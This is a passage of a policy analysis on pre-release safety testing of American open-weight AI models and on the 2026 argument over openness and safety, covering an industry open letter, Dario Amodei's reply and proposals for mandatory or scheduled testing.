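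The best published study of what a hostile user could do with American open weights is OpenAI's, which covers a model from August 2025. Ergo is much newer, and Raschka puts it level with Claude Fable 5, the best hosted model of June 2026. OpenAI's worst-case estimate is therefore 16 months out of date for the best American open weights.

Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a much larger sample. Among 7,902 projects on Hugging Face, those that documented how they had evaluated their models were also more likely to document risks. But among 789 models on the site's largest competitive leaderboard, the high performers were less accountable. The study covers limitations, biases and other risks in general, so it is only indirect evidence about tests for weapons or cyberattacks. Still, it is a reason not to assume that the developers of the best models also write the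 best safety documents.

### What caused the changes

Federal encouragement is unlikely to explain OpenAI's study. The Action Plan came out nine working days before gpt-oss, and OpenAI had allowed 14 working days just to carry out its reviewers' suggestions. The study must have been well under way when the plan came out.

The plan didn't ask developers to test open models, and the White House initially exempted these models from its later testing framework, as Dahlkamp and colleagues reported. Federal support could still have thinned safety work by encouraging new developers to release models without asking them to test those models first. Showing this would require evidence that the support led to those releases.

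Funding or procurement conditions would be more direct evidence of a federal effect, but there is no sign that an existing federal contract made a developer run any of the tests in the table. Hedlin describes the Energy Department's Genesis Open Models Initiative as promoting open-weight models. He proposes that the government go further by adding new incentives, paying developers for models that meet set performance and safety standards and favouring secure American open models in procurement.

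State and EU laws are also a weak explanation for most of the releases, because many fall below the compute thresholds. Inkling may be an exception. It probably exceeded the EU's lower threshold, so European law may have influenced Thinking Machines' tests, though the company might have run them anyway.

International commitments probably did more than these laws to produce the risk frameworks. According to Krishna and colleagues, Amazon published its framework as part of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, months before the Action Plan. METR traces the first such policy to September 2023. The frameworks are the closest thing to a joint standard in the record, but each company sets its own thresholds.

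Commercial rivalry better explains the releases themselves. Amazon said that customers had wanted a model from the company, particularly an open-weight one from an American provider (Mzekandaba, 2026, *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo*). *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists other commercial motives: investors may want to protect the companies they own, and large companies such as NVIDIA, which sells the chips, may want to lower the price of products that complement their own.

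Rivalry could also shorten testing. Reflection released Beam's weights only 11 days after the model's preview, but Thinking Machines faced the same competitors and still held back Inkling-Small for further tests. No developer appears to have said publicly that competition made it drop a test, though developers would have little reason to admit this.

Rising capability is the only one of these causes that a developer has clearly cited as its reason for a particular test. Google cited it for its check of Gemma 3's CBRN knowledge. But capability can't be the whole explanation, because NVIDIA and IBM also improved their models at science and programming, and the searches found no comparable tests from either company.

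### The argument over openness and safety

On 24 July 2026, NVIDIA and many other companies published an open letter urging policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the release of the Chinese model Kimi K3 triggered the campaign. Nine of the 11 developers in the table of marks signed the letter. Ai2 and Thinking Machines are not listed as signatories, but that doesn't mean they disagreed with it.

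The signers argue that closed models can fail or suffer breaches in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They add that open weights let outsiders help develop safeguards. Lambert, who helped build OLMo, similarly argues that open models support the research and education on which long-term safety depends.

These are good reasons to expect more safety research after a release, but they don't show that developers test more beforehand. The letter's signers accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and ask the government to invest in shared evaluation frameworks, but they don't pledge to test their own models. Nine of the main developers signed, so the letter could have set a joint standard for pre-release tests.

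Outsiders also get less to examine than the argument suggests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Without it, outsiders are less able to check a developer's account of the training data.

Hedlin's argument about safety practice is stronger. Chinese open models will spread whether or not American companies compete with them, so if those companies withdrew, users would be left with models whose safeguards America has little influence over. The United States has many of the leading safety researchers and an estimated 75% of the world's computing capacity. Hedlin thinks it could use them to develop guardrails that are hard to remove, then spread those methods through its own releases. It would also be easier for the American and Chinese governments to agree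 on common standards if both countries had comparable models.

The argument depends on American developers producing such safeguards, but so far they have shown little sign of doing so. None of the releases in the table has a published test showing that its refusals survive a determined attempt to remove them by fine-tuning. OpenAI ran such a test on gpt-oss and found that the model's refusals did not survive.

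Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to the letter three days later in *Our position on open-weights models*. He opposes a ban and calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", but he wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He also disputes that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

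His best example is biology. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years even when everything goes well. Software companies can often fix a flaw in days, so evidence that open models help defenders in cybersecurity wouldn't prove the same for biology.

Anthropic sells closed models and would benefit from rules that slowed its open competitors. Amodei denies that this is his aim, and the proposal he supports would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. The exemption would probably cover small models like OLMo, but Ergo would be an obvious candidate for testing.

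The letter's signers have an answer to critics like Amodei, which is that protections should address "real and demonstrated harms" instead of assuming that closed systems are safer. This is reasonable for a hosted model, but thousands of people may have copied an open-weight model before anyone demonstrates that it causes harm. A test before release can demonstrate the danger earlier, so if the signers would accept its results, they disagree with the critics less than it seems.

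The harder objection to mandatory testing is that American rules wouldn't bind Chinese developers. Amodei accepts that testing has to be global to work. He thinks China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons because it would be in its interest too. Until it does, the rules could delay the safer models while leaving the riskier ones available, which is Hedlin's main worry.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) describes American open releases as voluntary, one-off events that developers can't plan around. Leading companies want antitrust protection so that they can cooperate on security. As a compromise, the paper proposes requiring companies that use this protection to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models have passed independent risk evaluations.

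This would produce both more open models and more outside testing, which the voluntary push has not clearly done. The schedule is its weak point, because a company that had promised a model by a certain date would press the evaluators to pass it. The agreement would have to let the evaluators miss that date, and would work better if they also published their results.
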